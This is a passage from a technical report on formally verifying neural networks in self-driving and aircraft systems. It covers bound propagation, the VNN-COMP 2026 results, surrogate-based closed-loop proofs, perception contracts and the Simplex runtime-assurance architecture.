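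The arithmetic of a ReLU network is much simpler than its meaning, however. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, whose largest value over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. A ReLU network is therefore a collection of easy problems, one for each pattern, and it is hard to analyze because there are so many of them.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes the choice between symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, and machine learning as a compromise. Rules are usually easier to verify, but learned components scale better to complicated tasks. A car can use both by applying hand-written braking rules to the output of a learned perception network, but the network remains just as hard to analyze.

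### A logic puzzle inside a network

Probably no verifier will be fast on every network, because some networks encode hard logic puzzles, and verifying such a network means solving the puzzle.

Each clause of the puzzle is a condition like "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The question is whether any choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The translation into a network takes four steps:

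1. Give each variable an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. Give each clause a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is broken and 0 if it holds. The clause above is broken only when A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, so its neuron computes ReLU(C − A − B).
3. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these neurons. With inputs of 0 and 1, y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. Rule out values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let the output y₂ be the sum of these expressions over all the variables, and require y₂ ≤ 0.

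Some input produces y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v neurons, so translating it into a network takes little computation. If a verifier could always quickly determine whether a ReLU network can produce a given output, it could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The search for a forbidden output is also no harder than an NP-complete problem, because a computer given the right on/off pattern can quickly find an input that fits it. The search is therefore NP-complete. A single bad input proves that a network violates its requirement, but there may be no short proof that a network satisfies it.

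NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks may be far easier. The organizers of an annual contest for verifiers use 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, because the right answers are known in advance. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 cases.

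### Bounds instead of cases

Modern verifiers try to avoid going through the on/off patterns one by one. They use bound propagation, which pushes a whole set of inputs through the layers at once and computes limits on the output. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

This is just the absolute value of x, so y actually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.2.

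The simplest method tracks an interval for each neuron. Both x and −x range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x and so allows both to output 1 at once.

Linear bounds keep track of x. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

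ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is 1, so y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement. ReLU is never negative, so y ≥ 0, and the bounds match the true range of y.

Splitting the input at 0 gives the same answer without any lines. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and y = x. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x. In both halves, y lies in [0, 1].

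Lines alone don't always suffice. For example, the function y = |x| − |x − 0.5| on the same range needs four neurons and has a maximum of 0.5. The lines replace |x| by 1 everywhere, so the best upper bound they can give is y ≤ 1. Splitting the range at 0 lets the verifier use |x| = x on the positive half. There, |x − 0.5| is at least x − 0.5, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. On the negative half, y is −0.5 throughout, so one split is enough to give the exact bound of 0.5 for the whole range.

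### CROWN and branch and bound

CROWN applies linear bounds to networks with many layers. To find an upper limit on an output, it works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that could be either on or off by a straight line, using a line above ReLU where the neuron's weight is positive and a line below it where the weight is negative.
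3. The result is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of this sum over the permitted inputs.

The last step needs no search. If the sum is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, and each input xᵢ may differ from a central value cᵢ by at most ε, its maximum is

a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + b + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

In step 2, the lower line for an undecided neuron can be chosen freely from the lines αz with α between 0 and 1, since all of them lie on or below ReLU(z). Different slopes can give very different final bounds. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds.

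If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It divides the problem in two, either by splitting the input range or by treating one neuron's on and off cases separately. It then recomputes the bounds for each part, drops the parts for which they prove the requirement, and divides the rest again. Most verifiers also search directly for an input that breaks the requirement. With k undecided neurons, the worst case is 2^k parts, so the running time can still grow exponentially, but good bounds can prove the requirement for huge numbers of on/off patterns at once.

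The size of the input set matters so much because it determines how loose the lines are. For a neuron whose z ranges from l to u, the largest gap between the upper line and ReLU is −ul/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 5 for [−10, 10]. Later layers multiply these gaps by their weights and add them. With a small enough ε, most neurons are always on or always off, and those neurons have no gap.

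### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consisted of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN with branch and bound on graphics processors. It had also won in 2025, when seven tools were ranked (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

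The winner solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. That figure includes 1,182 cases in which it showed that the requirement was false, so it produced 1,982 proofs. Nearly a third of the problems involved tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and it solved all of those. Its results on the problems closest to embodied AI, and on some of the hardest, were much more varied:

| Networks | Parameters | What may change | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
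| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Five numbers that describe an encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera position or angle, very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | Not stated | Pixels of a 52 × 52 image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
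| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | Not stated | Every pixel, by up to 1, 2 or 8 grey levels | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much verifiers have improved. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. They used Reluplex, the first solver of its kind, and according to Christensen and colleagues the computation it needed grew exponentially with network size. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The 47 refutations also count as successes, because they identify inputs for which a network breaks its requirement.

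The VGG16 result shows that some requirements can be proved even for a network with many millions of parameters. VGG16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, and the winner proved all 18 requirements. But these requirements concerned robustness around particular photographs. The ACAS Xu requirements specify what the system should advise in a given kind of encounter, which engineers can state because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning.

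The object-recognition problems are closer to what a robot needs, because the camera moves. The permitted movements are around 0.00001 m along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a camera recording 20 frames a second moves 1 m between frames. If each proof covers 0.00001 m in either direction, a single metre of approach takes 50,000 proofs, for one obstacle in one light. Computing power might make that feasible, but the next obstacle needs its own set of proofs. To simplify the problem, the requirement also lets each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest value during the movement. A proof still holds for the real images, because they lie within those limits, but a refutation may use a mixture of pixel values that no camera position produces.

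No tool proved any requirement for the traffic-sign networks. These networks are unusual in that most of their weights are +1 or −1, which lets them run on cheap hardware. Although one of them classified 96% of German test signs correctly, the winning tool found an input change that broke the requirement in 36 of the 45 problems.

**Training for provability.** Designers can train a network so that the bounds stay tight. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers trained this way, each checked on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 still ran out of time, and the worst network timed out on 14% of its images. These timed-out checks would take about 35 days of computing if run one after another.

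Such training also reduces accuracy. One network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 of 255 grey levels in each pixel classified 57% of the unaltered test images correctly, on a task where ordinary networks exceed 95%. The verifier could certify only 35% of the images as both correctly classified and robust. A car with a provably robust but much less accurate perception network could easily be more dangerous than a car with an ordinary one.

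The competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It solved 46% of the problems, 544 of them with proofs. This understates what simple bounds can do, because several benchmarks excluded the problems that basic CROWN could prove. Because of this selection, the 94% success rate also doesn't measure the share of a real car's requirements that a verifier could settle.

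Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI can evidently help speed up verification by writing faster tools. We don't yet know how much further this goes, and the problems in the competition came with their requirements already written out.

Some tools now offer a weaker result when a proof would take too much computation. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a mode that uses conformal prediction to bound a network's output, so the result again depends on how well the calibration data represent the road.

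### Wrong answers and rounding

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A proof from an unsound verifier is no more conclusive than a test result. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which gave one, gave wrong answers in the main track. The published totals combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof would make an unsafe network look safe. Agate had the largest total, 955, but most of these errors were harmless: its developer traced the tool's poor showing partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

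False proofs are also hard to catch. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark consists of 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image network. Its designers had removed most of the problems for which they could find a counterexample, which makes it a poor test of soundness. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but its perfect score needs independent checking, because on another benchmark of 72 requirements it gave wrong answers for seven of the eight that were false.

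To catch wrong answers, competition organizers now include synthetic problems with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. The winner's one wrong answer came from this set. A longer-term remedy is to require each verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as Rocq does for Claude's proofs. Ladner and colleagues name this as a goal for future competitions. Proof checking would be especially useful for a verifier written largely by an AI agent, because nobody would have to trust the verifier's code.

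**Arithmetic on real hardware.** Even a flawless proof can fail to describe the machine in the car. Most proofs treat numbers as real numbers, with unlimited digits. A chip that uses 32-bit numbers keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation. For example,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000

equals 1 in exact arithmetic. On the chip, the sum in brackets rounds to 100,000,000, so the result is 0. If the chip does the subtraction before adding the 1, it gets 1. A proof that the result always exceeds 0.5 would be mathematically correct and wrong about one of the two calculations. Different chips add up the inputs of a neuron in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

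Numbers inside a real network are seldom this extreme, and the errors are usually tiny. They matter when an output is very close to the limit, as when two labels have almost equal scores. The competition had to change its rules for this reason. The organizers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement and another could still refute it under the rules. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the conditions exactly, and a counterexample that worked only if the output was allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counted against another tool's proof.

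Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving a stricter requirement than they need, with a margin larger than any possible error. A distance estimate with a metre to spare can easily absorb that margin. The verifier can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding in its own calculations never makes the result too optimistic. The French tool PyRAT, which came third, is designed to remain sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

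Engineers often compress a network before installing it, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits, and the compressed network computes a different function from the trained one. They can verify the compressed network directly. NNV3 can also prove a property for a range of weights at once, which would cover the compressed network if its weights stay within that range.

Other layers of software can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a data-compression library that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The bug was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software the program runs on, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

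### Could interpretability replace a proof?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the inner parts of a network compute. If they fully succeeded, engineers would know what the on/off patterns mean and could examine a network somewhat as they examine code.

Suppose they found that the stopping car's network estimates distance from how far below the horizon the bottom of an obstacle appears. This works on a flat road, where the distance is H/tan θ for a camera at height H and an angle θ below the horizon. With the camera 1.5 m above the road, an obstacle at 43.3 m appears about 2 degrees below the horizon. If a slope makes that angle half a degree smaller, the formula gives 57.9 m, and the car brakes far too late. Engineers who knew about this rule would test the car on slopes or exclude steep roads from its operational design domain. If they had only a high score on flat-road images,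 they might never think to do either. Interpretability could also reveal that a network recognizes bears by the snow behind them.

But to use such an explanation as a proof, engineers would have to show that the network really follows it for every image. Let D(y) be the distance that the simple rule gives for the reading y, and p(y) the network's estimate. If

|p(y) − D(y)| ≤ δ for every possible y,

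then the network's error is at most the rule's error plus δ. The difficulty has moved into δ. To find a δ that holds for every image, someone has to verify the network, with all the costs of bound propagation and branching. Researchers normally measure the agreement on sample images instead. They may also alter an inner value and observe whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, which is better evidence that the network uses the rule. It is still evidence from samples, and the network may do something else entirely in thick fog.

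An explanation could reduce the computation needed for proofs, for example by suggesting which neurons to split first or how to divide a large network into parts with simpler requirements. For now, interpretability is better suited to finding faults and choosing tests than to establishing the limit E needed for the stopping car's safety case.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that people should stop assuming that powerful neural networks must themselves be deployed. A network could help discover an algorithm, which engineers would then write as ordinary code and prove correct. This looks increasingly realistic for software with a clear requirement, such as braking rules. But nobody has yet extracted a short program that recognizes pedestrians as well as a network does, and proving such a program correct would still require a definition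 of "pedestrian".

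## Proving the whole loop safe when a camera is part of it

A proof about a network's output on a set of images, however large, does not show whether a car stays safe. If the stopping car's network overstates the distance by 5 m in a single frame, just as the car reaches 43.3 m, braking starts only one frame, or 1 m, late. If it does so in every frame, braking starts 5 m late and the car crashes. A proof that the error never exceeds 5 m is consistent with both cases. The outcome depends on the sequence of errors as the car moves, which in turn depends on the brakes, the policy and later images.

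### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes every state that a vehicle could get into. Engineers choose a set of starting states R₀ and apply one turn of the control loop to all of them at once:

R_{t+1} = {f(x, π(p(h(x, ξ)))) + w : x in R_t, ξ in Ξ, w in W}

W is the set of allowed disturbances. If none of the sets R₀, R₁, R₂, … contains a crash state, a vehicle that starts anywhere in R₀ is safe under every condition in Ξ for as many steps as the analysis covers.

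The exact sets of reachable states soon take on complicated shapes, so verifiers enclose them in simple ones such as boxes. An enclosure that contains all the reachable states, and usually some others, is called an over-approximation. If it contains no crash states, neither does the exact set. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach that state.

For example, suppose the stopping car has no reaction time and its policy is to brake at 43.3 m or less from the obstacle. A set of such cars are all travelling at 20 m/s, between 43 and 44 m away. One step of 0.05 s later, they are between 42 and 43 m away. The nearer ones have slowed to 19.7 m/s, and the others are still doing 20 m/s. The smallest box around these distances and speeds also includes 42 m at 20 m/s, a state that no real car is in. A car in that state would need 1 m more to stop than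 the real car at 42 m.

The next step starts from the whole box, including the impossible car. A bigger box also allows a wider range of images, which loosens the bound on the network's output and widens the range of braking commands. The boxes can therefore keep growing until they touch the obstacle, even if every real car stops in time.

Verifiers limit this growth by dividing the starting states into small cells, or by bounding several steps together to preserve the link between distance and speed. They can also work backwards from the crash to compute the backward set, which contains every state that could lead to the crash. With perfect perception, the stopping car's backward set contains every state in which the distance is less than 0.5v + v²/12. If an over-approximation of the backward set doesn't overlap the starting states, the car is safe.

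### No equation for the camera

For a car that brakes in a straight line, f is a short formula, and bound propagation can handle p and π if the networks are small enough. But h has no formula, so a verifier can't compute every image that the states in the current set could produce. Letting every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount is a poor substitute. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that if a set defined this way is big enough to contain a night-time image, it also contains images that no camera could take.

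In a scene with known geometry, an equation is sometimes possible. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives limits on each pixel when things in the scene move, then passes those limits through the controller and the dynamics to get the reachable states. But geometry alone doesn't determine what fog or a dirty lens does to an image. Researchers have three main ways around this:

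- **A surrogate.** They train a small generative model to make images from a state and a few extra numbers, and prove the loop safe with this model in the camera's place. Whether it can make every image that the camera can is left open.
- **A perception contract.** They state a limit on the perception error and prove that the loop is safe whenever the network respects it. They then test separately whether it does.
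- **A disturbance family.** They render two images from the same spot, one clear and one foggy, for instance, and prove a bound for every blend of the two. Whether real fog resembles any of the blends is left open.

### Aircraft taxiing

Much of the early work concerned an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the ground ahead, and a network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the error in its heading. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 4,000 runs of the system in a flight simulator, starting up to 8 m off the centreline. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the line in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

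The causes of failure included dim early-morning light, an intersection with another runway and the aircraft's own shadow in the afternoon. The failures disappeared when the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. Retraining on more varied images reduced runway departures to 0.6% in the best version.

Simulated runs can find failures but can't rule out others. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera in a similar system with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, engineers train a generator, which makes images, against a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. This generator made 8 × 16 pixel images from the aircraft's position and heading plus two extra numbers. Joined to the perception network, it formed a single network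 with four inputs instead of 128, which existing verifiers could handle.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of the right heading is near the centre after 16 seconds. But the proof covers only images that the generator can make. The training images came from 200 m of one runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for later work, so the proof doesn't cover the early-morning light in which TaxiNet failed.

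Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, modelled only the controller and the aircraft, in coarse steps, without the camera or the network. They then computed the weakest assumption about perception under which the aircraft stays on the taxiway. This assumption permits any harmless error. For example, when the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because each makes the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong.

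That gives engineers a precise requirement for a perception network without anyone having to define what a runway looks like. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the requirement, and suggest using it for testing, training and monitoring. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces the camera and the network with error rates measured on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was heading straight, the network recognized this in 67.5% of images. A standard tool then calculates the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway. The result assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change.

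### Perception contracts

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a formal definition. Let R be a set of safe states, and let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract permits in state x. The contract has two conditions:

- **Conformance:** p(h(x, ξ)) is in M(x) for every x in R and every ξ in the stated conditions.
- **Correctness:** f(x, π(x̂)) is in R for every x in R and every estimate x̂ in M(x).

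For the stopping car, M could allow overstatements of distance of up to E metres. Correctness then follows from the stopping formula, without any images. But conformance is claim 5 of the safety case, and it is as hard to prove as before.

Lin and colleagues address the correctness half with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates, for every state, how close the system comes to danger if the perception errors are always the worst that the bound permits. Their safety guarantees are significantly tighter than those of tools that propagate sets of possible states forward step by step. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables when done on a grid, and the method doesn't supply the error bound it relies on.

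An experiment by Miao and colleagues shows how much safety depends on conformance. They simulated a car that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, on three tracks, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when the car used two real perception networks.

They then used a contract in reverse. For each estimate, a second network generated a set of possible true states that could have produced it, and the controller acted on the riskiest of them. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe cases safe and lengthened trips by only 2.8% on average. If conformance had held, their theorem would have guaranteed safety in all 45. In the 12 cases that remained unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside the generated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2%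 of the time, which is far too low for a safety case.

### Emergency braking

The most complete result with a surrogate concerns emergency braking. The car starts up to 60 m from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 m/s, and has to stop before it gets there. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced the camera with a GAN that makes greyscale images. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and could not decide 3,868 of them. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, by trying the cheapest methods first:

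1. Simulate 5,000 random starts within the cell. One crash is enough to mark the whole cell unsafe.
2. If there is no crash, compute forward sets, using the same kind of linear bounds as CROWN, and split the cell where the bounds are too loose.
3. If that fails, bound several steps together.
4. For what remains, carry the forward set part of the way and work backwards from the crash to show that the two never meet.

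| Surrogate and verifier | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Working backwards settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, more than all the other methods combined. Bounding several steps together settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells that the earlier verifier had left open.

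Most of the 3,464 unsafe cells are unsafe because the car cannot brake hard enough to stop in time. Full braking in this benchmark slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so stopping takes at least v²/15.86 metres, which is 56.7 m at 30 m/s. No controller could avoid the crash from nearly a third of the starting states, so a better controller might have succeeded in only a few of the unsafe cells.

For colour images, Cai and colleagues' GAN was too large to fit in the graphics processor's memory. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a much smaller generator, a stochastic world model with about 29,000 parameters. With this model they decided over 80% of the cells. Nearly all of the rest were cells they had not yet analysed. They estimate that analysing the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

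The new generator, a world model, also makes the proof easier to interpret. A GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so when a proof covers a range of them, we can't tell which conditions that includes. The world model's only extra input is the height of the sun. It's therefore clear that the proof covers every height from the horizon to directly overhead, but not fog or rain.

The choice of perception network makes a large difference to the cost. Many modern vision networks use attention, in which the network calculates how much each part of an image should influence the others. Verifiers don't yet have efficient bounds for it. Akinwande and colleagues gave three networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting with the same block of cells:

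| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Mean distance error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Large attention network | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Attention alone roughly halves the number of proofs, and size accounts for the rest of the drop. But the large network is more than twice as accurate as the others, so an engineer who picks the network that is easiest to verify would get a worse estimate of the distance. Even the large network is tiny compared with those in commercial cars.

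### Steering in fog that nobody drove through

Ghalan and colleagues used a disturbance family to verify networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. There is no intermediate distance estimate on which to place a contract. They used a method based on DAgger to train four small networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, one network learned only from clear images and the other from clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The car travels at a constant 8.94 m/s (20 mph).

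**The steering tolerance.** The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. The next step is to find the constant steering error Δδ that would use this up:

1. A car with wheelbase L and speed v turns at a rate of about (v/L)δ for a small steering angle δ. A steering error Δδ therefore produces a heading error of (v/L)Δδ·t after t seconds.
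2. The car drifts sideways at v times its heading error, or (v²/L)Δδ·t.
3. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives a sideways offset of v²T²Δδ/(2L).

Setting the offset to 0.668 m, with L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, gives Δδ = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance in those units is 0.0120.

T is the time that a steering error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway, using the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and kept the same value for the arterial. The highway results therefore do not test the tolerance independently, although a fairly wide range of T would give the same results.

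**The blend.** At each of many points along the road, the simulator renders a clear image and one with the disturbance at full strength. The family between them is

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier handles one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces, uses CROWN to bound the steering on each, and compares those bounds with the steering on the clear image. The average difference along the road must stay within 0.0120. Ghalan and colleagues use an average because a brief error to the left followed by one to the right hardly moves the car. When they used the worst single frame instead, the test rejected networks that drove well.

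On the highway, the proofs agreed with the simulated drives in all six cases with a disturbance. On the arterial, the network trained on clear images left the lane in fog, at night and in low sun, and the verifier certified none of these cases. In fog, the average bias was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 times at strength s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.87 times at s = 0.60. A verifier that checked only full-strength images would have wrongly approved the network in fog and low sun.

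Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the intermediate strengths. This is doubtful because the car left the lane in full-strength fog, where the average bias was only 0.69, and nobody has yet driven it at s = 0.41. The average covers the whole road, so it may have hidden a large error in one corner. The fog result is also very close to the limit. If T were 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s, a bias of 1.01 would be within the tolerance. The low-sun result is much better evidence that checking only the two ends of a family is unsafe.

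### Clean drives without a certificate

On the arterial road, the network trained on all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, yet the verifier certified neither case. Each drive has one fog strength for the whole road, but the proof has to hold even if the strength differs at each of the 133 points where the verifier checks the steering. Ten possible strengths per point would give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving.

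No single strength pushed this network outside the tolerance, but the researchers found sequences of strengths that did. The bias was 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and, in the opposite direction, 1.210 times at night. These are actual outputs of the network, so tighter bounds would not remove them. Whether they matter depends on how the disturbance can vary. Fog comes in patches, and street lamps make a road alternately lighter and darker, but a real road is unlikely to have exactly the pattern that pushes the steering the same way at every point. Letting the strength change only gradually from one point to the next might make the test more realistic.

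A certificate also doesn't mean the car drives well. The same network was certified in low sun, where its worst position used all of the 0.668 m, but not at night, where it used less than half of that. The proof limits only how far a disturbance can move the steering from its value on the clear image, and that value can be poor.

### Does the proof hold on the road?

These proofs hold for a surrogate or a simulator, not for a real car on a road, and the researchers largely accept this limitation. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera, and that they trained and tested it on simulated images. Ghalan and colleagues describe their proofs as part of a safety case, not a substitute for one.

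Researchers have tried to measure how closely the surrogate matches the camera. Katz and colleagues calculated the distance, in pixel values, from each training image to the nearest image their generator could make. Akinwande and colleagues compared structural similarity, for which 1 is a perfect match. Their colour model scored 0.823 on images held back from training. The greyscale GAN, for which they decided all 10,000 cells, scored only 0.449. Differences in the training scenes may explain part of that gap, but the most complete proof still concerns images that don't look much like the simulator's, let alone a real camera's.

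Even a close visual match may not be enough. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula that reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A surrogate's images therefore have to look like the camera's and produce the same output from the network. The team also couldn't use real photographs for their blends, because the clear and foggy pictures in the available data came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint as well as weather.

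Akinwande and colleagues also cite evidence that failures found in world models occur on real machines. This evidence supports using surrogates to look for faults, since engineers can recreate a suspected failure on a test track. It gives much weaker support to a proof of safety, which is wrong if the surrogate omits even one kind of image that leads to a crash.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, have a more developed reply. They attach a separate confidence to the claim that the model fits the place where the machine will work:

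1. For each small region of states, they count how often the perception network gives each estimate, and turn the counts into ranges of probabilities.
2. A verifier finds the worst result that those ranges allow, which gives a probability of safety of at least 1 − β.
3. In a new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the network's error rates there fall within the old ranges.

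The combined claim is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the machine is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. The test used a simulated agent that moves to a target whose position it can only estimate. In unchanged conditions, the agent always succeeded and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. When the estimates were shifted by ten different amounts, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence fell to zero in all ten cases.

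A guarantee that visibly lapses in unfamiliar conditions is far better than one that still appears to hold when it no longer does. But the test left out smaller shifts in conditions, because the researchers couldn't determine whether those environments still fitted the model. The reported confidence is also a median over all regions, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them, possibly including the dangerous ones. The method also needs the true state for every new image. For the stopping car, that means measuring the real distance to obstacles with a more reliable instrument, and repeating this for each new city or season.

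## Safety filters and fallback controllers

If a car carried such an instrument all the time, a short program could use it to overrule the network. Engineers would then have to verify only that program, the instrument and the brakes, and the network could stay as hard to analyze as it is now. This is the idea behind runtime assurance, in which a simple component checks a complicated one while the machine runs and overrides it when the machine nears danger. It rests on three premises:

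- The checker recognizes danger in time.
- A safe action still exists at that moment.
- The checker works from the true state, or from an estimate whose error has a known limit.

For the stopping car on a dry road, a few lines of arithmetic show when to brake and that braking then will stop the car in time. Giving the checker the true state is much harder, because the checker has to detect obstacles to guard against them.

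### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out the standard design, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. A learned controller normally controls the system. The design adds a fallback controller simple enough to verify, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers.

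Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. At each step, the monitor computes every state that the learned controller's next action could lead to. If all of them are in R, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever actions the learned controller outputs.

If the stopping car's reaction time is ignored, R contains every state in which d is at least v²/12. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34.5 m from the obstacle, and the monitor checks it every 0.05 s. Holding that speed until the next check would leave 33.5 m, more than the 33.3 m the car needs to stop, so the monitor allows it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would also leave about 33.5 m, but the speed would rise to 20.1 m/s, from which stopping takes 33.7 m, so the monitor rejects that action and the fallback brakes.

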